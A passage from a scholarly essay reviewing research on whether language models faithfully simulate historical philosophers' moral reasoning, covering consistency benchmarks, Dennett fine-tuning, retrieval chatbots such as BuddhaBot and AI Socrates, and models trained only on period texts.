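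Considering more factors helps a general adviser, but reasoning within a tradition also requires leaving some out. If a model simulating a Stoic counts the loss of his health as an evil and weighs it against acting unjustly, its reasoning contradicts the Stoic doctrine that only virtue is good.

### Keeping to one theory

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked whether models apply a single ethical theory consistently. They wrote four scenarios, each with three questions framed in terms of duty, three in terms of overall benefit and three in terms of character. Three fairly small models answered all 36 questions. Human annotators and a program built on Gemini translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers looked for contradictions between answers to questions of the same kind.

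They report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent, but that figure comes from one scenario, in which seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Over all four scenarios, their individual results add up to conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for duty, 7 for overall benefit and 3 for character. (The averages they print for the last two are somewhat higher than these counts imply.)

Even the lower rates are hard to interpret, because the arguments in some of the questions support opposite sides. In the scenario with the 78 per cent rate, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the shop. One question contains the argument that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another contains the argument that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with the question of whether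 this is morally correct, but "this" refers to the lie in one and to telling her the truth in the other.

The answers themselves are more informative. When the question appealed to a universal duty, Llama 3.1 8B gave an answer that a strict Kantian could not accept. It said that people could see the lie as an "act of compassion" and that whether it was right depended on "the motivations and consequences".

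In another scenario, a manager has to decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules. The question described leniency as the golden mean between harshness and weakness. Llama used the language of balance, then answered that leniency could be right if the company valued compassion, and that dismissal might be the only right option if it valued strict rules. For Aristotle, the mean depends on what a person of practical wisdom would judge, not on the employer's culture. Putting the question in a theory's terms was not enough to make Llama reason from that theory, though nobody had told it to answer as Kant or Aristotle.

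Larger models mix theories too. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 and two open models reason through 1,200 moral questions in four steps. Another model divided 100 points among five theories at each step. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 per cent of the answers.

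These changes may be smaller than they sound. The leading theory typically got about 35 points, compared with 20 for each theory in an even split, so a modest change of emphasis could put another theory in the lead. The instructions for the third step also told the models to consider several perspectives.

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models. With step-by-step reasoning, the models' accuracy was 60.8 per cent when they could combine theories freely and 53.4 per cent when they had to use only one. The researchers conclude that combining theories helps. But lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model is simulating a thinker badly. The correct answers in these benchmarks largely reflect ordinary present-day judgement, so a model that reasoned faithfully as Kant or Bentham would have to give some answers that count as wrong.

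### Reasons before and after a choice

A model may also choose first and find a reason later. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone will die. The models either reasoned before choosing whom to save or chose first and then explained. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist (such as saving more lives) and half deontological (such as treating everyone equally).

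The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, which gives a score between −1 and +1. The score averaged +0.05 when models reasoned before choosing and +0.23 when they explained a choice they had already made. So the models used both kinds of reason about equally in the first case and leaned towards consequentialist reasons in the second.

Whether models reasoned before or after choosing also affected their choices. They chose to save the larger group more often when they reasoned first, with a score of 0.79 compared with 0.64. Explanations given after the choice therefore had to justify a different set of choices, which may account for some of the shift in reasons. But reasons given first also predicted the choices better, so it is better to ask a model simulating Kant for its argument before its verdict.

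In the same experiment, different reasons accompanied the same verdict. Models that often counted lives tended to save the larger group, and so did models that often appealed to the equal value of every person.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked more directly whether stated reasons match choices. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas and had other models classify more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. These run from fear of punishment at stage 1, through respect for law and social order at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. About 86 per cent of the models' answers were classified in the two highest stages, which about 20 per cent of human adults reach. Telling a model to respond as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

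The models' reasons and choices mostly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage arguments for choices that Kasat and colleagues assigned to lower stages. The researchers suspect that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral judgement without the reasoning.

The evidence on this question is weak. Kohlberg defined his stages by people's reasons, and he thought people at the same stage could disagree about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. So it is unclear how a choice can belong to a stage. The researchers acknowledge a possible circularity, because Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models to say.

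Kohlberg's scale might still help detect a failed simulation. Confucius appeals to the relationship between father and son to defend a son who conceals his father's theft of a sheep. A marker using the scale would probably put this defence at stage 3, though Kohlberg's critics would attribute the low score to a flaw in the scale rather than in Confucius's reasoning. A simulated Confucius who gave a stage 6 defence would probably have replaced the relationship with a universal principle.

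### How much does the name contribute?

A model can associate a famous name with certain conclusions and repeat them without deriving them. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested a related possibility with fictional characters. They gave three models a profile of each character and compared their responses with those they gave when a neutral label replaced the character's name.

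On a benchmark that scores responses from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average score for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 without the character's name. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 3.25 to 3.23, which could be chance, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not fall. On a second benchmark, a model acting as judge preferred the responses written with the name.

The name helped a little when the model also had a profile. The test may understate the effect, because the other characters' names stayed in the text and a model could often guess whom it was playing. The effect could also be much larger for philosophers, since a persona prompt for Aristotle may contain only his name. But relying on a name is not always a fault, because a model may have learned to associate Epictetus with his arguments as well as his slogans.

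A tester could adapt Peng and Chen's method by describing an unnamed school that holds the Stoics' premises and asking the model what that school would advise in a new case. The tester could then change one premise, for example by making health a genuine good. If the school's advice about risking one's health stayed the same, the model would not be using the premises.

Longer descriptions do not always help. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a newsletter article, describes an experiment that compared 404 people with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. People with "dark" personality traits gave less weight to moral norms, and the models reproduced this tendency when playing such people. But their responses as the Machiavellian, the narcissist, the psychopath and the sadist were nearly the same and showed almost no regard for norms, even though the researchers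 had explained how the four differ. A model could likewise give Confucius, Aristotle and Seneca nearly the same moral reasoning. However, a model might keep doctrines apart more easily than personality traits, because doctrines have arguments behind them.

Taking dilemmas from old books does not solve the problem either. A tester could ask a model whether a senior official should skip the mourning period for a parent to serve his country in a crisis, and count "no" as the Confucian answer. But a model giving its own view might also say no, because bereaved people need time off. Confucian officials themselves disagreed in 1577, when China's chief minister, Zhang Juzheng, stayed in office after his father's death. A yes-or-no answer shows what the model decided and, if the tester repeats the question, how firmly, but not whose reasons it followed.

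### Does it matter what produced the answer?

All these tests rely on a model's stated reasons, which may differ from whatever produced its answer. A model simulating Kant could write a good argument about treating people as ends even though a learned preference for cautious medical advice determined its verdict. *Lie to Me* (2026), which examines models that reason at length before answering, cites earlier findings that written reasoning is often unfaithful in this way, even in ordinary use, and that the problem varies with the model and the task.

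Huang and colleagues used the internal activity of two open models to partly predict how the 100 points would divide among the ethical theories at a given step. Their predictions were 17 to 22 per cent closer than those of a baseline that considered only which step it was. These models therefore encode something related to ethical theories, but that may not be what decides their answers.

Many readers of a simulated thinker can ignore this worry. A student who wants to know why Kant opposed using people as means needs an argument that follows from Kant's premises, and she can check that by reading it. She can judge a lecturer's explanation of Kant the same way, without knowing whether the lecturer is a utilitarian.

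This reply works for an argument that the reader can check, but less well for someone who has to trust the next answer, because an argument that did not produce the verdict is a poor guide to what the simulated Kant will say about another case. A tester can address much of this problem without looking inside the model by changing the facts, as in the case of the secret withdrawals, and seeing whether the verdicts follow the stated reasons. If they do across many varied cases, what happened inside the model matters little for teaching or advice.

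### Faithful to a textbook

A model could pass all these tests and still be faithful only to a textbook version of a tradition. *MoReBench* uses the theories of Kant, Bentham, Aristotle, Gauthier (1986) and T. M. Scanlon (1998), and Huang and colleagues use the same five. None of the five is Confucian or Stoic, and Samway and colleagues acknowledge that their own two categories come from Western philosophy.

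The categories are also modern. Anscombe introduced the word "consequentialism" in her 1958 essay on the moral "ought", and "virtue ethics" became the usual name for a rival theory only in the following decades. According to Nokhiz and colleagues, a virtue ethicist tells the truth because honesty is essential to being a virtuous person, which is a fair summary of the modern theory. But Aristotle's chapter on truthfulness, in Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is mostly about people who boast or play down their merits, and he says that honesty in agreements belongs to a different virtue. A model could give reasoning that fits the modern summary without knowing either point about Aristotle.

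Specialists in Chinese philosophy could use *MoReBench*'s method to write criteria from the *Analects* and the *Mencius*. In the case of the stolen sheep, they might give credit for explaining why it is upright for a son to stay silent, and deduct points for appeals to privacy or to a duty that everyone owes equally. They would disagree on some points, such as whether to give credit for the argument that silence helps the son reform his father.

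## Does giving a model the thinker's own writings help?

A model's moral reasoning may sound like a textbook because the model learned about the tradition mostly from textbooks, encyclopedias and web pages. Developers can try to fix this by fine-tuning the model on the thinker's own works or by having it retrieve passages from them when it answers. The best-known experiment fine-tuned a model on the works of a living philosopher, who could answer the same questions as the model.

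### Imitating Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote short answers to their ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and they collected four answers to each question from the model. They discarded answers that were too short, and two others, but never chose answers for their quality.

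Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer from the five, and were right 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected at least 80. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, at 48 per cent. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, picked his answer 24 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. The phrases of six or more words that the model shared with Dennett's works were mostly stock expressions, so it was not simply copying him.

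The experts mistook one of the model's answers for Dennett's about half the time, but each question had four model answers, so on average they chose any given one about 12 per cent of the time. They rated the model's answers 2.34 out of 5 for resemblance to what Dennett might say, and his own answers 3.73. GPT-3 is now very old, and experts would probably mistake a current model's answers for his more often.

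### Why a good imitation can hold the wrong views

One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five experts chose this answer, while eleven chose a model's answer that some existing robots have beliefs. Their choice was reasonable, because Dennett's early work seems to attribute beliefs to machines quite freely. Dennett later told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence, since he does regard chess computers as very limited agents of a sort.

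The experts had picked the answer that best matched what they knew of Dennett from his books. Dennett could explain what he had meant, but with Aristotle we would have only the experts' expectations to judge the answers by.

On free will, eleven experts preferred a reply from the model that described different types of freedom, including freedom from physical constraint. Almost any philosopher who thinks free will is compatible with determinism could have written that. The reply was hard to tell from Dennett's own writing partly because it committed him to so little, and a modern gloss is hard to tell from the original for the same reason.

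Experts can also recognise the real author for reasons unrelated to his views. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model nearly always used surnames. Experts could have picked out Dennett's answers to those questions even if the model had stated his views perfectly.

Some of the model's answers were nothing like Dennett's. The experts gave 1.20 out of 5 to one that included a description of consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Ordinary participants, who judged whether a real philosopher might say it, gave it 3.59, above their average for Dennett's own answers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that people who don't know an author's work may mistake such a model's output for the author's views, and that students may be tempted to question the model instead of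 reading the books.

Researchers can't repeat this experiment with thinkers who have died, or extend it with Dennett, who died in 2024. The closest substitute is to hide a genuine passage and ask the model the question that the passage answers, but a general-purpose model has probably been trained on all of Aristotle's surviving works many times over and may have memorized the passage. A fair test needs a text that wasn't in the model's training data. Scholars are slowly reading charred scrolls from a villa at Herculaneum, many of them Epicurean treatises, and could use a newly read one to test a simulated Epicurean.

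That familiarity also limits what fine-tuning can add. In a comment on *Philosophical Uses for LLMs*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Ben Levinstein reported that he had fine-tuned a small Llama model on the Socratic dialogues and found the results "not very interesting". He assumed that the dialogues were already in the model's training data. This was one informal trial, but his explanation is plausible. Fine-tuning did help a model imitate the prose style of 1914, but style is a separate matter from moral reasoning.

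### An Epicurean and the experience machine

In the first century BCE, the Roman poet Lucretius set out the philosophy of Epicurus in *On the Nature of Things*. The research analyst Kelly Truelove made LucretiusGPT, a version of ChatGPT customised to be especially familiar with the poem. This kind of customisation adds instructions and documents but doesn't change the model's parameters.

Truelove gave LucretiusGPT four modern thought experiments and asked what position Epicurus would have favoured. Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* reprints the answer about the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives its users any experiences they like, indistinguishable from real ones. LucretiusGPT answered that Epicurus would refuse to enter because the machine offers an illusion of pleasure instead of genuine tranquillity and freedom from pain, and because he valued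 the truth about nature.

The goal in this answer is Epicurean. Lucretius opens his second book by saying that nature demands only a body free from pain and a mind free from care and fear. The answer's argument is harder to find in the poem. The contrast between authentic and merely pleasant experience comes from Nozick, who devised the experience machine to refute people who, like Epicurus, think only pleasure is good in itself. Epicurus wanted his followers to understand nature because ignorance made them afraid of the gods and of death, and he wrote that people without such fears would have no need of natural science. LucretiusGPT also produced the argument that artificial experiences would disturb the user's peace of mind, but a user who cannot tell them from real ones would have no reason to be disturbed.

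A better argument follows from Epicurus's own premises. He held that pleasure reaches its limit once pain is gone and can only vary after that, so people already free from pain and fear would gain nothing by entering. It is less clear what he would tell someone in constant pain.

Truelove also asked for the answer in verse. LucretiusGPT's poem raises the question of whether such pleasure can be true "When the senses deceive". That phrase contradicts Lucretius, who argues at length in his fourth book that the senses do not deceive us and that our mistakes come from judgements the mind adds.

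Philosophers debated this in the comments on the post. Will Roberts objected that a program that predicts words cannot find out what counts as a good objection to an interpretation. Kenny Easwaran replied that readers of philosophy judge an argument for themselves, so its origin does not matter. Easwaran is right about whether a hedonist should enter the machine, but readers need the texts to judge the historical question of whether Epicurus would have refused. A commenter called mario had a more modest request for a model supplied with all of Kant's works in German that could answer questions about the obscure ones. Retrieval seems better suited to answering such questions than to inventing Kant's opinions.

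### How retrieval works on one question

Suppose a man tells a simulated Confucius that his father died a year ago, that he now feels at peace, and that he would like to stop mourning. Before anyone asks anything, the retrieval program has divided its library into passages and turned each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program turns the man's question into a list as well, and compares it with every passage, usually by cosine similarity:

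sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The result is close to 1 when q and p point in nearly the same direction. The program gives the model the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, and tells it to answer from them.

The best match should be *Analects* 17.21, in which Zai Wo wants to mourn for one year instead of three. How the program divided the text can determine the answer.

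| What the program fetches | The answer it supports |
|---|---|
| The exchange as far as "If you can feel at ease, do it" | Yes, since you feel at peace |
| The whole of *Analects* 17.21 | No, your peace shows that you lack something |
| The whole passage and *Mencius* 7A39 | It depends on whether anything prevents you from mourning longer |

All three answers could quote real words and give a correct reference.

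A complete passage can still mislead the model. If the library holds an English version that translates *ren* as "benevolence", the model may explain that Zai Wo, who is said to lack it, was unkind. Keeping the Chinese text avoids relying on one translator but leaves the model to interpret *ren*. Educated readers in late imperial China usually studied the *Analects* with Zhu Xi's notes, whereas a model given only the passage fills the gaps from the rest of its training data. Adding the notes would help in simulating an official of 1700, but they would give a simulated Confucius a theory of the cosmos that he never held.

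The model may also interpret the right passage through modern concepts. Even with all of Analects 17.21 in its prompt, it could explain the three years of mourning as healthy time to process a loss, but Confucius's reason was that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms.

Retrieval can even make Skinner's mythology of doctrines look better supported. A program that always returns its five best matches will return five passages for a question about Confucius's theory of human rights, and the model can then assemble a theory from them and cite them as sources. The program can avoid this by returning nothing when every match scores low, provided the model then responds that it has no relevant text.

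### Socrates at a bar

As part of the Humanitext project, classicists at Nagoya University in Japan built Humanitext Antiqua, which retrieves Greek and Latin texts from the Perseus Digital Library and other collections, searching by meaning instead of keyword. In the summer of 2025, visitors to a bar in Tokyo could consult the project's AI Socrates about their worries. According to Humanitext's *BAR AI Socrate Event Report Released* (2025), about 96 per cent of the 314 survey respondents were satisfied or very satisfied, and many found it easier to talk to than a person.

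Satisfaction is a poor measure of fidelity here, because a faithful simulation of Socrates might have received lower ratings. In Plato's *Meno*, a man Socrates has been questioning compares him to a fish that numbs whatever touches it, and in the *Apology* Socrates says his questions have made him many enemies.

Socrates also wrote nothing, so a model can be given only other people's portraits of him. Plato's and Xenophon's portraits differ, and Plato's Socrates refutes people in some dialogues and sets out long theories in others. In an interview with IPM, the literary scholar Martin Puchner says that making a Socrates chatbot from Plato's text is basically what Plato did, because both let people engage Socrates in dialogue. That is a fair defence of the project. But Plato had philosophical ideas of his own, and scholars still disagree about how much of his Socrates is historical, so a chatbot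 that followed his example would be another literary version of Socrates.

The Nagoya team has worked on some of the weaknesses of retrieval. Its publications, listed by Humanitext, include work on a platform that links Aristotle's texts to ancient commentaries, and in February 2026 one member gave a talk on a pilot evaluation of search accuracy. Good search is necessary, but it doesn't show that the model reasons from the passages it retrieves.

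### Scripture first, explanation second

Kyoto University's BuddhaBot began in 2021 with a Japanese translation of the *Sutta Nipata*, which The Japan Times (2025) says is considered the oldest collection of the Buddha's discourses. The first version returned only the words of scripture. Its co-developer Seiji Kumagai, a professor and Buddhist monk, told AsiaNews (*BuddhaBot Plus*) that that version often struggled to give clear answers. In 2023 the team added ChatGPT to create BuddhaBot-Plus, which first answers in the words of scripture and then generates an interpretation (Kyoto University, 2026).

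In an example from Arab News, a user who wanted to start using social media received a line of scripture praising people who "stick to nothing and have nothing extra". ChatGPT explained that each individual is free to decide, and that it is important to have only necessary things. But much of the *Sutta Nipata* praises wanderers who have given up home, family and possessions. The explanation is a clear case of a modern gloss because it turned renunciation into personal choice and moderate consumption.

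Because the scripture comes first, a reader can at least compare the explanation with it. Kumagai hoped that adding more scriptures would make the answers more reliable. That might have produced a better quotation here, but the explanation was wrong even though the quotation was already good.

No specialist seems to have published an evaluation of these chatbots' doctrine. AsiaNews reports that about 200 monks in Bhutan will test the English version before a full launch planned for 2027. They could judge doctrine far better than visitors to a bar, if the developers ask them to record errors as well as whether they find it useful. But they train mainly in the Tibetan Buddhist tradition, and the *Sutta Nipata* belongs to the Pali canon, so they may notice departures from their own school more readily than departures from this text.

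The Kyoto team has also built bots for particular thinkers. Buddhistdoor Global mentions one for the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu and another for Shinran, a thirteenth-century Japanese teacher. Naming the speaker makes the model less likely to blend several schools. The team's newer Protestant chatbot, by contrast, draws on both Luther's *Small Catechism* and the Westminster *Shorter Catechism*. These differ on the Lord's Supper, so a single Protestant answer has to follow one or blur the difference. In Luther's catechism, the bread and wine are truly the body and blood of Christ, while in the Westminster catechism, believers receive his body and blood by faith and not in a bodily manner.

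### Two Confucian schools in one library

The same difficulty arises in the one project that has applied retrieval directly to rival schools of Confucian ethics. In a University of Chicago thesis, *Cultural Interpretation Through Computational Collaboration with AI*, Luo (2026) tested seven models, ranging from small open models such as Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Luo gave them a library on China's Song and Ming dynasties (960–1279 and 1368–1644), which held primary sources from two Neo-Confucian schools, which Luo calls rationalist and idealist, along with official histories and studies of cities. Luo asked the models to trace how the meanings of loyalty, ritual and *ren* shifted across the period.

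Luo judged how well the models based their reasoning on the documents, understood the period, interpreted the texts and worked as collaborators. The models differed significantly in how well they placed the concepts in their historical setting. Luo concludes that models can assemble documentary evidence under human guidance but should not interpret the texts on their own. These findings compare models with one another, so they don't show what the library contributed. Measuring that would require asking the same model the same questions with and without the library.

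A retrieval program could confuse the two schools' views of *ren*. For Zhu Xi, the leading rationalist, *ren* was the principle of love, and he criticised earlier Confucians who explained it as being one with all things. Wang Yangming, the leading idealist of the Ming, taught that a person of *ren* forms one body with everything and feels regret even on seeing broken tiles. A search for passages on *ren* may return passages by both men. If the model merges them, it will produce a well-sourced doctrine that neither of them held. Labelling each passage with its author and date, and searching only the writings of the thinker in question, would prevent much of this confusion.

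The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Song-Ming Confucianism* notes that Neo-Confucians also often disputed how far to defer to the classics. Wang wrote that he would not accept a statement his mind found wrong, even if it came from Confucius. A simulation of Wang that settled every question by quoting the *Analects* would therefore be using the wrong method, even with good sources.

### Do language models suit primary sources?

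Some historians doubt that language models can handle primary sources at all. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots what a Japanese schoolgirl had written in her diary about Saipan, a Pacific island that US forces captured in 1944. The entry is about the battle there, and Sand had translated it for his students from a privately printed edition that is not online. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no such record. ChatGPT invented quotations, and Google's Gemini Pro said that the girl had worked as a typist on Saipan and that her diary opened with a line that comes from a soldier's diary. Sand had not mentioned the battle, but ChatGPT and Gemini both placed the girl in it.

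Gemini also described the girl passing from pride and duty to profound disillusionment, as a present-day reader would want her to. The real girl spent the battle in the Japanese countryside, and her entry ends with the hope that she will be no weaker than the women who had died on the island. Sand thinks chatbots oversimplify the historical record by relying on the most popular sources, though he hesitates to generalise from one quick test.

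The philosopher P. D. Magnus applies this criticism to philosophy in News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026). Philosophers look at what Descartes actually wrote to understand his position, and Magnus argues that language models "aren't built to stress over verbatim originals". He allows that there may be a way around this but calls that a guess about the future.

Retrieval is already a partial solution, because it answers the complaint that models make up their sources. The Kyoto and Nagoya systems search texts, and a program can copy a passage directly from its library so the model can't misremember it. A reader can then check the quotation. But retrieval would not have helped with the schoolgirl's diary unless someone had added it to the library, and it cannot recover the lost books of Chrysippus.

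Giving a model the thinker's own writings does less to prevent omissions. Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine's Silences*, reports on a year of reading prison records from nineteenth-century Havana with a model. The model's typical error was to leave something out, such as a note in the margin or the line recording a prisoner's death. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, because checking what the model wrote doesn't show what it left out. A simulated Confucius that quotes only half of *Analects* 17.21 makes the same kind of error, and a reader who checks the quotation against the book will miss it unless they read the rest of the passage.

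The reader also has to know enough about the subject to recognize errors. Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, asked ChatGPT about an antisemitic children's book of 1938. It pointed her to a real entry in Goebbels's diary, but in a later session it said that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Another time, it gave her a link to a neo-Nazi edition and called it a scholarly resource. She noticed these errors because she already knew the material. Anyone building a library for a simulated thinker therefore has to choose the editions carefully and tell users which ones they are.

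The strongest claims against the models are already out of date. Humphries (2026) reports in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that OpenAI's newest model can research an open historical problem from beginning to end. Breen (2026) expects in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that historians who work with such models will make many discoveries, but adds that the models do best when the sources are fully digitised and someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Aristotle's works are fully digitised, but no one can clearly prove or disprove a claim about what he would have thought of organ markets.

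### With the book open

Nobody appears to have published the simplest test of whether the original texts help. A researcher could put questions about the stolen sheep, natural slavery and the death of a child to one current model under three conditions: with no source text, with the relevant passage, and with the passage and a commentary. Specialists would then mark the answers without knowing which condition produced each one.

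Some of the answers appear almost word for word in the texts, so the model could score well by copying. The tester would also need new cases, such as a son who discovers that his father has been stealing from a pension fund. If the model says the son should go to the police when it has no texts, but defends his silence for Confucius's reasons when given *Analects* 13.18, the text has made the difference. If it is given the whole passage and still reasons from a duty owed equally to everyone, adding more texts is unlikely to help, because the problem is how the model interprets them.

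## Would a model trained only on period texts do better?

If a model reads all of *Analects* 13.18 and still reasons from a duty owed equally to everyone, it probably learned to reason that way from its training text. Training only on period texts is meant to prevent this, since the model learns nothing from later writing. Several models trained this way now exist. Most are in English, with cutoffs between 1875 and 1946, and at least one is in classical Chinese.

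### The case for leaving the present out

In 2024, the psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues proposed using models of this kind in behavioural science as stand-ins for people who have died. Underwood and colleagues quote their hope that the models could capture the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the training texts. The French Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD*, which advertises a research post on "simulating the dead", makes a similar case.

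A present-day model playing a Victorian has to suppress most of what it learned from later texts. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on Polish writing from 1800 to 1918 and notes that they have no later knowledge to suppress. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer training on a single period's text to fine-tuning or editing a modern model for the same reason.

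Period training also seems to affect values, which prompting often fails to change. While preparing their experiment, Yakura and colleagues had Talkie, the model trained on English from before 1930, and GPT-5.5 complete sentences about twelve contested moral subjects. The two models took opposite sides on ten of them. Talkie called striking a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse" and interracial marriage "unsuccessful". It gave these answers without being told to adopt old-fashioned views. GPT-5.5 at first avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 attempts, so the researchers restricted its answers. They had chosen subjects on which opinion has often changed, so ten out of twelve overstates how much the models disagree about morality in general.

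Period training could help even with questions about the present. Rorty's educated Aristotle has learned some later facts, but when a chatbot plays him, the user isn't told which ones. Ancient texts contain nothing about kidney transplants, so the user of a model trained only on those texts would have to explain transplants in the prompt. The prompt would then record everything this Aristotle had learned about modern medicine. Without an explanation, the model's answer would be a guess, like *TimeCapsule*'s description of a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

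### Five models

Talkie became public on 27 April 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). Its training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on books in Harvard's library. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training texts end at different dates. Alex Liu (2026) presents the Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840*.

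| Model | Language | Parameters | Training text | Dates of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | English | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Before 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | English | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1700–1913 |
| Ranke-4B | English | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Up to end dates between 1913 and 1946 |
| TimeCapsule | English | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words | 1800–1875 |
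| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | Before 1840 |

All five are weak by current standards. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Talkie scored 49.8 per cent, against 48.8 for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. The test is in modern English, which puts Talkie at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues selected questions on timeless subjects and rewrote them in old-fashioned prose, Talkie scored 52.3 per cent and GPT-2 XL 41.2. Even so, a model at this level would struggle to work out what Stoic premises imply for a new case.

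### How later text gets in

A date cutoff excludes later texts only if the library catalogue dates them correctly. In TypewriterLM's main source, a journal volume can be listed under the year its series began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. Luo and colleagues traced the model's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes. They also report that Talkie correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

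Old Chinese texts are harder to date, because the open collections list at best a dynasty for each book. In Liu's first attempt, a program assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus was supposed to cover texts up to 1840, but it contained modern works and hardly any from the Qing dynasty (1644–1912). When Liu gave the model the Qing reign names up to the one in use in 1840, it predicted the first character of the next reign name, which began in 1851.

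Liu then had a language model classify the books by title, category and opening lines, and wrote rules to delete later passages. The new model no longer predicts the next reign name. But an audit found at least four books that may have been written too late to include, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

These leaks look small when researchers test for facts. Luo and colleagues asked several models about events after their cutoffs, and none showed knowledge of more than 0.9 per cent of them, even under a lenient standard. They add that later social values may also have leaked in, which is difficult to detect because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them.

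### Learning to talk without learning to be modern

After pretraining, a model can only continue a text. It needs examples of questions and good answers to learn to answer questions. Developers normally get these from people living today or from other language models, and either source can bring back the attitudes that the cutoff was meant to exclude. For example, a model meant to simulate a Stoic might learn Stoicism from ancient books and then learn from modern dialogues that a good answer acknowledges everyone's feelings.

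Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building every answer from a historical passage. If V(p) is the set of words in passage p and A is a short list of words such as "the" and "this", they accepted an answer y only when

words(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A

They allowed small corrections for changed word endings and scanning errors. They also included answers from earlier texts in the first 1,000 examples, and later added dialogues from catechisms, the Greek satirist Lucian and parliamentary debates.

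This rule excludes modern words but not every modern idea. For example, "A man must follow his own heart" uses only words that Victorians had. Present-day models also had some influence, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples and a language model ranked the candidate answers.

Talkie's developers used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides as part of its conversational training. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested early versions, thinks Talkie has a good knowledge of the 1920s but that this training gives the chatbot a manner closer to that of a late Victorian parlour (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, 2026). The training also used feedback from a modern AI system, which Luo and colleagues consider a source of anachronism.

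Classical Chinese has suitable texts for this training, because the students of many Neo-Confucians wrote down their teachers' conversations. A model trained on Zhu Xi's conversations would learn to answer like a twelfth-century teacher. That would help it simulate Zhu Xi, but when simulating Confucius, it might explain at length what the Confucius of the *Analects* leaves his students to work out. Liu has released Lüshi-1840 only as a base model, so for now nobody can ask it questions as they would a chatbot.

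### Two ways to score a period answer

Underwood and colleagues' *Chronologic* is the most thorough comparison of period-trained and ordinary models so far. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man. The researchers avoided famous authors. When they removed 60 unusual names from some of the books, four models could not fill in any of them.

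The questions fall into three groups. In 359 cloze questions, the model must supply a missing phrase or sentence. In 273 others, it must write a passage or a line of dialogue. The remaining 234 test knowledge, inference, or whether the model can tell that a question has no answer yet. For example, an engineer writing in 1924 could not explain the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s.

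Most questions specify who is speaking. One asks how important the British historian Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one that the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, a passage from an 1882 colonial government report, is authentic in style but credits Macaulay, which was not Basu's view.

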